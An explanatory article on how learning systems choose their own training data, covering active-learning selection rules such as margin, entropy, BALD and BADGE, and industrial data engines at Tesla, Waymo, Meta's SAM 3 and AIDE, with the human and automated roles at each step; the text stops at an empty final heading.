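# Self-directed data collection: how learning systems find their own failures and ask for supervision

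## What it means for a model to direct its own data collection

In self-directed data collection, a machine learning system helps choose the examples it learns from. The system looks for cases it handles badly, gets the right answers from a person or some other source, and trains on the result. The oldest and best-studied version is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples someone will label. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines the term broadly, as any learning in which the program has "some control over the inputs on which it trains".

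Consider a program that sorts photographs from wildlife cameras by species. At its centre is a model: a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each species. Training means adjusting those values until the outputs match a set of known answers. Each known answer is a label ("fox", "badger", "empty frame"), and the annotator is whoever or whatever supplies it. Here that is a biologist, but it can also be a program that checks answers, or another model. (Earlier researchers wrote "oracle".)

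Suppose the cameras have taken two million photographs and the biologist has time to label two thousand. The unlabelled photographs the program can choose from are called the pool. For most of them, the model returns about 0.99 for one species. For a blurred animal at dusk, it returns 0.48 for fox and 0.45 for dog, so the program moves that photograph to the top of the biologist's queue. The program then adds her answer to the labelled set and retrains the model. The model's "doubt" is only a number computed from its outputs, and it can be badly wrong. A model may well return 0.99 for fox when the photograph shows a species that appears nowhere in its training data.

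The data distribution is the mix of inputs the model receives in use, including how many are night shots, how many are empty frames, and how rarely a lynx appears. To measure how well the model performs on that mix, developers keep a held-out test set of labelled examples that they reserve for this purpose and never train on. The biologist's two thousand photographs can't serve as the test set because the program picked them for being difficult.

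When new labels arrive, developers often fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It is common with language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can then answer questions, write code or respond to customers. A label for a language model can be a category, a corrected reply or a person's preference between two responses.

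Having a model choose which examples to label is worthwhile only because labels cost so much more than raw data. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking up individual speech sounds 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Rarity is the other problem. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, point out that if one text in a thousand belongs to the category of interest and there is money to label 500, a random sample will usually contain no members of the category. Nobody can train a useful classifier on such a sample. Researchers still judge a method of choosing examples against a random baseline, which spends the same labelling budget on examples drawn at random.

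### The loop in five steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weak spot | The current model and its outputs, sometimes with verdicts on them | Single doubtful or wrong cases, or a description of a kind of case that goes badly |
| Gather examples of it | Those cases or that description, and a source of data | A batch of unlabelled examples |
| Obtain labels | The batch, an annotator and a budget | The same examples with answers attached |
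| Retrain | The new labels, usually some or all of the old ones, and a model to train | A candidate model |
| Measure again | The candidate, the model it would replace, and a held-out test set | Scores, a decision to keep or drop the candidate, and a fresh list of failures |

In classical active learning, the first two rows are one step. Finding a weak spot also gathers the example to be labelled, because the weak spot is a single item already in the pool. The procedure of Lewis and Gale runs the current classifier over every unlabelled example, has a teacher label the few about which the classifier is least certain, and trains a new classifier on everything labelled so far. It repeats these steps for as long as the teacher is willing to continue.

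Finding a failure and asking for supervision become separate steps when the weakness is a kind of case rather than a single example. If a wildlife model fails on animals photographed from behind at night, a person or a system has to notice what the misclassified photographs have in common and look for more like them. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that does this to repair small language models already in use. The system is run by an agent, a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a database and a command line. The agent receives a log of the deployed model's answers, each with a verdict and, where needed, a correction. It sorts the failures into groups and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as failures caused by a badly written prompt. For each remaining group, it writes new inputs designed to trigger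 the same mistake and runs the deployed model on them, to check that the weakness is systematic and not a fluke of the log before it builds a training set.

It is also hard to measure whether the model has improved. The agent in *Pioneer Agent* accepts a retrained model only if it reaches a target score on the known failures and, in a held-out sample, gets wrong no more than two answers that the old model got right. The second condition matters because a model can improve on one kind of input while getting worse on another. Lewis and Gale pointed out that the labels collected in the loop are not a random sample, so the teacher can't use them to judge how good the classifier has become or when to stop. They left that question open. A more recent version of the loop, described in *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), stops when the labelling budget runs out or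 when the model meets some criterion, such as no longer changing much. A separate test set is still needed to measure how good the resulting model is.

### Choosing from a pool, deciding on a stream, composing new examples

The wildlife program works from a pool. It can score and rank every photograph, then take those at the top of the list. Settles judged this setting the most common in applied work, and it suits any problem where a lot of unlabelled data can be collected at once.

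In a stream, items arrive one at a time, and the system must decide whether to request a label for each one or let it go. A forest camera with little memory and an expensive satellite link would have to work this way. It can't predict whether something more useful will walk past in an hour, so it typically needs an uncertainty threshold above which it requests a label. In both pools and streams, every request concerns something that really occurred.

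The third possibility is for the learner to compose the example itself. It is then not limited to existing data, but the annotator may not be able to answer. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, anticipated this problem with the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a system would have to produce a realistic simulated X-ray showing just the features in question. A few years later Lang and Baum tried composed questions on handwritten digits. As Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. This is close to what one should expect, because a learner trying to locate a boundary exactly will ask about points on the boundary, where people don't agree.

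The problem is less severe when an experiment, rather than a person looking at a picture, supplies the label. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant strain with a growth medium. The label was whether the yeast grew. Choosing experiments this way cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with choosing them at random, and threefold compared with running the cheapest experiment.

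Language models have revived the idea of a learner writing its own examples. In 1994 Lewis and Gale dismissed this for text because they thought anything a learning algorithm wrote would probably be unreadable. That objection no longer holds, and Xia and colleagues treat generating examples as a standard alternative to selecting them. *Autodata* (2026) describes one way to choose which examples to generate. An agent writes problems, tests them on a strong model and a weak one, and revises its instructions until it gets problems that the strong model solves and the weak one mostly doesn't. The strong model's success is some evidence that a problem has an answer, but the gap between the two models doesn't show whether such problems resemble those the weak model will meet in use.

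### Three degrees of self-direction

"The model chooses its own data" can describe very different divisions of labour.

At the lowest degree of self-direction, people fix the task, the categories, the pool of examples, the budget and the timetable, and the model only ranks the examples. The wildlife program works this way, as do most systems in the active learning literature.

At a higher degree, the system also decides what kind of data to seek. *Pioneer Agent* does so when it groups failures and chooses which groups to work on. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a possible future model that continuously assesses its own weaknesses and chooses how to get data about each, by crawling new sources, exploring an environment or writing examples. Existing systems often involve a person in this decision. *DriveFoundry* (2026) is a data engine for autonomous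 driving, which means it repeats a cycle of deploying a model, collecting cases it handles badly, labelling them and retraining. Driving failures show where supervision is missing, but human reviewers identify which records need correction.

At the highest degree of self-direction, the system also supplies the labels and decides when to retrain. *Pioneer Agent* comes close when it starts from only a task description. The agent finds public datasets or has a larger model write examples, builds its own test set, trains, and stops when the score passes 0.96. It may lower that threshold if it concludes the remaining errors are beyond the small model's capacity. When the agent repairs a deployed model, either an AI judge or a human reviewer may evaluate the model's outputs, and the human's verdict overrides the AI's.

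The model that directs data collection may not be the model being trained. The agent in *Pioneer Agent* is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model. It trains far smaller models, which don't direct anything. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service model for a food-delivery company on the model's own failures in live conversations. An outside frontier model inspects the conversations, decides whether the trained model or some other component was at fault, and constructs the repair. Engineers fix faulty tools and instructions, and a person approves every release. Jiang and colleagues call the result "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous".

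The developers deliberately kept diagnosis outside the trained model. They reasoned that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its errors, because its outputs would make later training data worse. Over five rounds, the rate of failures found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. An AI inspector produced that number, so it is reassuring that customer satisfaction also improved, from 4.6 percentage points below the commercial model being replaced to 1.7 points above it. A model can evidently improve a lot without making many of the decisions itself.

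Jiang and colleagues also classify systems by the role people play. In a human-in-the-loop system, someone reviews each update. In a human-on-the-loop system, improvement runs automatically while people oversee and control deployment. A closed-loop system runs without human intervention. They describe their own system as human-on-the-loop.

### Where the idea came from

The theory began with what a learner gains from asking questions. Angluin formalized several types of question in 1988. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. Her example is the poker concept "the first hand beats the second." The learner could make a membership query about two specific hands, or an equivalence query proposing that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or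 three cards of equal value.

A learner that chooses which points to have labelled can need far fewer labels. Suppose the points on a line from 0 to 1 are positive on one side of an unknown boundary and negative on the other. Locating the boundary to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ random labelled points, as Cohn and colleagues note. A learner that chooses its points can ask for the label of the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat, which takes on the order of $\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ questions. Ten questions shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

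Freund, Seung and colleagues observed in the early 1990s that most early work had the learner construct its inputs. In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, Atlas, Cohn and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed an alternative. They separated drawing an example from finding out its label, which earlier theory had treated as a single step, because drawing an example is often much easier than labeling it. Their selective sampling draws examples from the real distribution and requests a label only where classifiers that fit all the labels so far could still disagree. On a test of whether a small electric power system was secure, a network trained on 3,000 random points had an error of 0.86%, compared with 0.56% when half of the 3,000 were chosen selectively. Cohn and colleagues later showed that a cruder version, which relies on one network's own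 uncertainty, can fail. When the first random sample missed one of two separate positive regions, ten further rounds of queries included no points near that region.

Lewis and Gale used one classifier anyway, because it was practical, and named the method uncertainty sampling. They worked with 319,463 news headlines for training and 51,991 for testing, in ten rare categories. Each run began with three positive examples and added four headlines at a time until it had 999. The program looked up labels derived from the news agency's keywords instead of asking a human teacher. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do as well, though in one category no method worked. Lewis and Gale urged caution about the 500-fold figure because, in six of the ten categories, training on 999 chosen headlines gave better results than training on the entire set, which means their training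 procedure was making poor use of large samples.

Settles surveyed this work in 2009, organising the field by whether the learner selects examples from a pool, decides which to label as they arrive in a stream, or composes its own queries. His report opens with a toy problem of 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached an accuracy of 0.7, while one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling reached 0.9.

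## How people improve datasets by hand, and which steps have been automated

Early experiments on active learning started with a pool of data already collected and categories already chosen, but engineers who maintain a working product have to collect data and choose categories themselves, repeatedly.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late when another car cuts in front of it. An engineer watches recordings of several such cases and guesses at a cause. Perhaps most of the labelled examples show the other car already halfway across the lane line, so the model doesn't recognise a cut-in any earlier. Based on that guess, the engineer looks for recordings of cars just starting to move over, either by writing a search over stored recordings or by writing a trigger, which is a rule that runs on the cars and saves a recording whenever some condition holds.

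The recordings then go to annotators, who soon run into cases that their instructions don't cover, such as whether a cut-in begins when the car starts to drift or when a wheel touches the line. The engineer revises the instructions, and the annotators may have to redo labels that followed the old rule. Finally, the team retrains the model and turns some of the original failures into a regression test, a fixed set of cases that every later version has to pass, so the mistake can't come back unnoticed.

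Software can do much of the searching. Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes how the robotaxi company runs its cars' logs through a perception system too slow to use on the road. This offline system labels everything in view and records hundreds of attributes, such as each vehicle's speed, lane and distance. An engineer who wants examples of vehicles cutting in can search for them with a database query on those attributes. Comparing the offline labels with what the car detected at the time also reveals objects the car missed, without a separate query for each kind. Motional then runs the retrained models through simulated scenarios to check whether anything has got worse.

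### Tesla's data engine in 2021

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, presented the best-known example of the human-driven loop at a computer vision conference in 2021. Tesla was removing radar from its cars and needed a network that could judge the distance and speed of objects from cameras alone. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that 221 hand-written triggers were running on the fleet. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team took four months to develop them. Some fired on a disagreement, for example between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others fired in situations the engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof.

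Tesla tested each new network in "shadow mode", where it ran in customers' cars without controlling them. The system compared the new network's output with the older network's, the radar and what the driver did. Disagreements narrow down what people need to look at, though they don't establish which side is wrong. Engineers adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into unit tests, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained.

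The team repeated this loop seven times. The resulting dataset held one million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects, far too many for people to label by hand. Large networks produced most of the labels offline, where they could use later frames of a video to interpret earlier ones, and people checked and corrected the results. Tesla had therefore already automated most of the labelling in 2021, but its engineers still decided what to look for.

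Karpathy reported that the camera-only system had better precision and recall than the one it replaced. But the sensors, network and dataset had all changed at once, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much the triggers contributed.

Karpathy had hoped to automate more. In an earlier talk, about two years after he joined Tesla, he described a goal called Operation Vacation. As Electrek reported it, his team could almost sit back while the networks kept improving from the fleet's new data. But when someone at the 2021 talk asked whether triggers could be generated automatically, he replied that general triggers exist but don't represent the actual errors well. He said of the difficulty with tunnels, "That's something semantic that you as a person have to intuit".

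Once someone has named a problem, collecting examples of it is fairly mechanical. According to 42HOW (2022), Tesla said at its 2022 AI Day that it had difficulty judging whether a car at a junction had stopped. It gathered 14,000 similar videos from the fleet or from simulation and added them to the training set.

### AIDE: replacing the engineer with pretrained models

*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tried to automate the part that Karpathy thought a person had to do. The system improves a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. The only kind of failure it looks for is an object that the detector has no category for.

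The Issue Finder replaces the engineer who inspects errors. A captioning model describes an image, and a program compares the description with the detector's categories and predictions. If the description mentions a trailer and the detector has no such category, the program records an issue. The Data Feeder replaces the hand-written search. It uses BLIP-2, a model that measures how well text matches an image, to rank the stored images against a phrase such as "an image containing a trailer".

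The Model Updater replaces the annotators. One pretrained model proposes boxes and a different one names what is in them, because the first locates objects in street scenes well but names them poorly. The detector then trains on these labels together with its own confident predictions for the categories it could already detect. Without those predictions, the cars in an image of a trailer could go unlabeled, and training would teach the detector to ignore cars. When Liang and colleagues left the predictions out, the detector's score on previously learned categories was 1.58 instead of 26.6.

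The last component, Verification, corresponds to the regression test. ChatGPT writes descriptions of varied scenes containing the new object, BLIP-2 finds matching images, and a person checks the detector's predictions on them. The person labels the images the detector got wrong, and these are used for further training.

To evaluate the system, Liang and colleagues removed five categories from a combined collection of driving datasets and treated each in turn as new. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms.

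| Method | Score on new categories | Training and labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-v2, the pretrained model that proposes the boxes, used alone | 9.7 | $0.90 |
| AIDE with no human labels | 12.0 | $0.60 |
| AIDE after a person labelled ten failures | 14.2 | $1.59 |
| Training on all the human labels | 24.1 | about $1,005 |

AIDE gets half the accuracy of full human labelling at almost no cost. But adding ten human labels raised accuracy by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points by which the automatic pipeline beat OWL-v2. A little human correction still helped a lot, at least when it was used on cases where the detector was known to fail.

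The system also did much worse on some categories than on others. Of the images the Data Feeder retrieved, 99.3% were relevant for traffic cones but only 16.5% for trailers. The captioning model was right about trailers only 24.7% of the time, and the final score on trailers was 3.7. The experiments gave the system the name of each new category instead of relying on the Issue Finder to identify it, so they don't show how well all the steps work in sequence. Liang and colleagues warn that the language and captioning models can hallucinate, and recommend some human oversight for any safety-critical system.

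### Models check the labels and people take the hard cases

It is now more common to automate the checking and have people handle only what fails. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such process in unusual detail. SAM 3 is a Meta model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Each training example contains an image, a phrase and a complete set of outlines, called masks.

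In this data engine, one model proposes phrases for an image and the current version of SAM 3 draws the masks. Mask verification then accepts or rejects each mask, and exhaustivity verification checks whether any matching object still lacks one. If the set is incomplete, a person corrects it by hand.

People did all the checking in the first phase of data collection for SAM 3, which produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then trained a language model, Llama 3.2, on those human verdicts to do both checks. They tested the resulting AI verifiers on cases that several people had reviewed, comparing them with one reviewer and treating the majority answer of the others as correct. The verifiers matched or beat that reviewer. Over the next two phases, the team retrained SAM 3 thirteen times, and people worked mostly on cases the verifiers had rejected.

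The engine also searches for weaknesses in the current model. Given a picture of a grey Siamese cat, it generates related phrases that should not match, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and tries them on SAM 3. It keeps a phrase only if SAM 3 wrongly draws a mask over the cat. Training on more of these "hard negatives" made the model better at recognising when an object is absent.

To find out where the savings came from, Carion and colleagues timed people labelling food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the AI verifiers had been trained on. Labelling from scratch took an average of 90 seconds per image and phrase, and starting from SAM 3's masks saved only four seconds. Splitting the job into two checks and a correction reduced the time to 50 seconds, and having AI verifiers do the checks reduced it to 23. Most of that last saving came from phrases that matched nothing in the image,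 where the time fell from 30 seconds to 6. These phrases make up 88.5% of the dataset, so they heavily affect the average. In video, the staged process with human checkers took 40% longer than labelling from scratch but found 9% more objects.

The mask verifier usually worked on new kinds of image immediately, but the exhaustivity verifier first needed a few thousand human-labelled examples from the new domain. Carion and colleagues also tried training on food and drink data that no person had checked. When they mixed in an equal share of the existing general dataset, which people had helped to label, the results eventually matched those from human-checked data. Without the general data, the results were noticeably worse.

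Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has automated judging how well its cars drive as well as labelling images. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop, in which the driving model is trained in simulation with rewards and penalties, and an outer loop, in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving on real journeys. The system then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the driving model on them, and tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic analyses millions of road miles a week, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases.

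Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains even with a good Critic, because Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned to notice some hazard, all three could miss it. Waymo also feeds complaints from riders and local residents into the loop, and these are valuable partly because they don't come from the model.

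### Waiting for failures or planning a space of tests

All of these loops start from something that has already gone wrong, or is at least already in the logs. Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that this scales badly. Their example is a pair of incidents involving Teslas. In 2023 a car hit a parked fire truck in a fatal crash, and in 2025 a car knocked down child-sized dummies near a parked school bus. They think Tesla had probably fixed the fire truck case without fixing the general one, which is stopping for public service vehicles when pedestrians may be nearby. The example illustrates their argument but isn't strong evidence for it, because they infer the fix from a lack of further reports and the two cars were running different Tesla products.

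Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose a deployed model fails in $M$ scenarios, which fall into $K$ equal-sized groups, each with its own cause. One random scenario comes up each round. If the model fails on it, a reactive team tries to fix only that scenario and succeeds with probability $p_R$. A proactive team tries to fix the whole group and succeeds with a lower probability $p_P$.

When $s$ scenarios remain unfixed, the chance that the reactive team fixes one in the next round is $p_R \, s/M$, so the average wait is $M/(p_R \, s)$ rounds. Adding up the waits gives the expected time to fix everything, and the same reasoning applies to groups:

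$$E[T_R]=\frac{M}{p_R}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{1}{s}, \qquad E[T_P]=\frac{K}{p_P}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{s}$$

This is the coupon collector's problem. Someone collecting a set of cards at random spends much of the time waiting for the last few. With 1,000 scenarios and a 50% chance of success per attempt, the reactive team needs about 15,000 rounds, including nearly 5,900 for the last ten scenarios. If the scenarios form 100 groups of ten and an attempt to fix a whole group works 25% of the time, the proactive team needs about 2,100 rounds.

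The result depends on the assumption that a single fix can cover an entire group. Under that assumption, the proactive team wins in this example even if only 3.5% of its attempts succeed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears when failures have little in common or when group fixes are far harder than individual ones. They also assume that each scenario has one cause, all scenarios are equally common, and fixing one thing never breaks another.

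The proactive team in the proof still waits for a failure in each group before it acts, so the proof better supports drawing a general lesson from each failure than anticipating failures that nobody has seen. To anticipate failures, Chang and colleagues propose a "test space", a map of the conditions a system should handle, drawn from sources such as safety guidelines and driving handbooks. Developers would place each failure on the map and work on the whole surrounding region. Chang and colleagues list how to build the map and how to place failures on it as open problems. Tesla's tunnel trigger applied the same idea on a small scale, using an engineer's intuition instead of a map.

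### Who decides at each step

| Step | Human-driven: Tesla, 2021 | Mixed: SAM 3 | Mostly automatic: AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a failure | Engineers | Researchers, through the two checks | Researchers: an object with no category |
| Notice failures | Hand-written triggers and comparisons in shadow mode | AI verifiers trained on human verdicts | A captioning model |
| Choose what to collect | Engineers | Researchers choose broad subjects; models find images and phrases | The missing category becomes the search phrase |
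| Supply labels | Large offline networks, with human corrections | SAM 3 drafts, AI verifiers check, people correct | Pretrained models, then a person for failures found in Verification |
| Test the new model | Engineers, with shadow mode and unit tests | Researchers, on a benchmark with human labels | A language model proposes scenes; a person judges the answers |
| Decide to stop or release | Engineers | Researchers | Researchers |

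The steps in the middle rows are the most automated. The work there is repetitive, and someone has already decided what counts as a right answer. People still make the decisions in the top and bottom rows, even in AIDE.

What counts as a failure depends partly on what people want. AIDE can find objects its detector has no label for, but it wouldn't flag a car that recognises everything and brakes too hard. Waymo's Critic checks braking, compliance with traffic law and how smoothly the car turns, because people decided that passengers care about those things. More driving data wouldn't tell us how much comfort to give up for a little more caution.

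People can also use what they know about the world to predict what a dataset lacks. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to encounter many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which were missing from its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Anyone who knew that Santa Monica has a beach could have predicted this before the first car arrived, but a system that learns only from its logs can't discover the gap until surfboards appear in them.

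Some labelling questions have no answer until someone sets a policy. Carion and colleagues give the example of whether "mirror" includes the frame. They let annotators reject phrases that nobody could outline consistently, such as "it" or "blue", and collected test labels from three experts so that scoring could accept more than one reasonable interpretation. An AI verifier trained on human verdicts will reproduce whatever policy those people followed, including its inconsistencies.

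Finally, someone has to decide when the model is good enough. A search for failures will keep finding them as long as the model makes mistakes, and it doesn't determine which mistakes are tolerable. At Waymo, the Critic can verify a fix but doesn't authorise a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure to guide decisions on major changes, such as a safety-relevant software update or a move into a new area.

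## How a model scores single examples for labelling

Tesla's engineers wrote a separate trigger for each situation they wanted to catch. Classical active learning instead uses one formula, the selection rule, to score every example in the pool from the current model's outputs.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

For each photograph, the wildlife model returns a probability $p_k$ for every species $k$. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest of these and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. The three simplest rules need nothing else:

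$$\text{least confidence}=1-p_{(1)}\qquad \text{margin}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\qquad \text{entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The program requests labels for photographs with a high least-confidence score, a small margin or a high entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the species. It is zero when one species gets all the probability and highest when every species gets the same share. With four species, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39.

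If there are only two species, the three rules always rank the photographs in the same order. With more species they can disagree, as these made-up probabilities show:

| Photograph | Fox | Dog | Badger | Deer | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.28 |

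Least confidence picks photograph B, which has the lowest top probability. Margin picks A, the blurred animal at dusk, because fox and dog have nearly equal probabilities. Entropy picks C, where fox is well ahead but every other label still has appreciable probability. Margin and entropy rank the three photographs in opposite orders.

Each rule discards some information. Least confidence ignores how the remaining probability is divided, so one close rival counts the same as many distant ones. Margin ignores every species below the second. Entropy counts every species, which causes trouble when there are many. Suppose a model of 1,000 species puts 0.70 on one and spreads the other 0.30 evenly over the rest. The entropy is 2.68, nearly four times that of an even split between two species, though the answer is much less in doubt. If the aim is to get more answers right, margin is probably the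 most direct rule, because a label on a close call is the most likely to change which species comes top.

### Telling ignorance from noise

Suppose the model returns 0.5 for fox and 0.5 for dog on two photographs. One is a clear picture of a dog breed missing from the training data, and a few labels would teach the model to recognise it. The other shows a pair of eyes in the dark that no biologist could identify. The doubt about the breed is epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt that more data would remove, while the doubt about the eyes comes from noise in the task itself.

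Least confidence, margin and entropy give these two photographs identical scores. Labels don't make the eyes easier to identify, so similar photographs stay at the top of the queue round after round, and the biologist spends her time guessing. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and describes it as common in active learning.

One way to separate the two kinds of doubt is to compare several models. In query by committee, the developer trains $T$ models that all fit the labels collected so far, and asks about the examples on which they disagree. A simple score is

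$$1-\frac{\text{votes for the most popular answer}}{T}$$

Training many large networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers often form a committee from a single network by running it repeatedly with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) applies this kind of committee vote to text.

A vote, however, ignores how strongly each model leans. If one model gives 0.51 for fox and another gives 0.49, the vote is split even though the two models agree almost perfectly that the answer is a toss-up. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that keeps this information. They named it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With a committee of $T$ models it is

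$$\text{BALD}(x)=H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\right]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big[p_t(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities from model $t$ and $H$ is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty of the committee's average prediction. The second is the uncertainty that each model has on its own, averaged over the committee. Subtracting it leaves only the part due to disagreement.

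| Photograph | Model 1: fox | Model 2: fox | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New breed of dog | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Eyes in the dark | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

BALD measures expected information gain, which is how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, on average over the possible labels. Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every possible label of every photograph. With two million photographs and four species, choosing one example would take eight million updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoided these updates by using a symmetry. The information that the label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label, which can be computed from the models' outputs alone.

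They tested the rules on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and entropy and committee votes both did badly. On many of their real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, and they concluded that those datasets contained little noise. Comparisons on clean benchmarks may therefore make the simple rules look safer than they would be on messy data.

BALD recognises the eyes as unanswerable only if each model already returns a value close to 0.5 for them, and the models need some labels to learn that. Very early on, the models may be too inaccurate for their disagreements to be very informative, and Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking the first few examples at random.

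*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that uncertainty about a model's parameters isn't the same as uncertainty about the predictions anyone needs. Suppose one camera has fallen into a stream. The committee may disagree strongly about its photographs, and labelling them might greatly reduce uncertainty about the parameters but barely improve predictions on photographs of animals. BALD ignores which inputs the model will face in use. A rule that considered them would score a photograph by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about predictions on typical inputs.

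### Choosing a whole batch

These formulas score one example at a time, but retraining a large network after every label would take too long. In practice, the program picks a batch of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples, sends them for labelling, and then retrains.

If a camera takes 50 frames of the same blurred fox, all 50 get nearly the same score. When that score is high, all 50 go into the batch, though labelling one might have been enough. *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (2022) describes the cause as a loss of adaptivity, meaning that the program has to choose the whole batch before it can learn from any of the labels. The remedy is to accept some less informative examples in order to make the batch more diverse.

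The core-set method goes all the way to diversity and ignores uncertainty. It uses an embedding $z(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes for a photograph just before its final layer. Photographs that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. The method repeatedly picks the photograph that is furthest from everything already chosen or labelled:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{s\in S}\ \lVert z(x)-z(s)\rVert$$

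Here $U$ is the unlabelled pool and $S$ is the set of examples already labelled or picked. This method covers the pool well, but it uses labels on photographs the model already handles easily, and the furthest point is often just an outlier. It also depends on good embeddings. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, found that core-set often did worse than random selection on complex data, unless the network's architecture was suited to images.

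Their own method, BADGE, combines uncertainty and diversity by using gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how training on a labelled example would push the model's parameters, in both direction and size. The true label isn't available yet, so BADGE computes the gradient as if the model's top guess were correct. For the final layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to species $k$ is

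$$g_k(x)=\big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=\hat y]\big)\,z(x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the top guess and $\mathbb{1}[k=\hat y]$ equals 1 for that species and 0 for the others. The length of the whole gradient is

$$\lVert g(x)\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k p_k^2+1-2p_{(1)}}\ \ \lVert z(x)\rVert$$

If the embeddings all have length 1, photographs A, B and C from the first table get gradients of length 0.69, 0.73 and 0.62. A photograph with probabilities of 0.99 for fox and 0.01 for dog gets a gradient of length 0.014. Ash and colleagues proved that no other label would give a shorter gradient than the guessed label does, so the length of that gradient is a cautious estimate of how much the true label would change the model.

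BADGE picks the first photograph in the batch at random, and each later one with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Once one frame of the blurred fox is in the batch, the other 49 have almost no chance of being picked. Photographs with confident predictions all have gradients close to zero, and therefore close to each other, so BADGE rarely picks many of them.

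Ash and colleagues compared the methods across 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. Core-set often did better early in training, and the uncertainty rules did better later. Margin matched BADGE with batches of 100 or 1,000 but fell behind with batches of 10,000. BADGE was usually as good as the best alternative in each setting. This matters because a team can't easily try several rules and keep the best one, since each rule selects different examples and the team has to pay to label them.

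BADGE can still select a photograph that nobody could label, such as the one of eyes in the dark, because an even split between fox and dog produces a long gradient whether or not anyone could tell which it is. It also tends to pass over a photograph when the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label. Any rule that relies on the model's own probabilities has trouble with such confident errors, and finding them takes other methods.

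### When the probabilities themselves are unreliable

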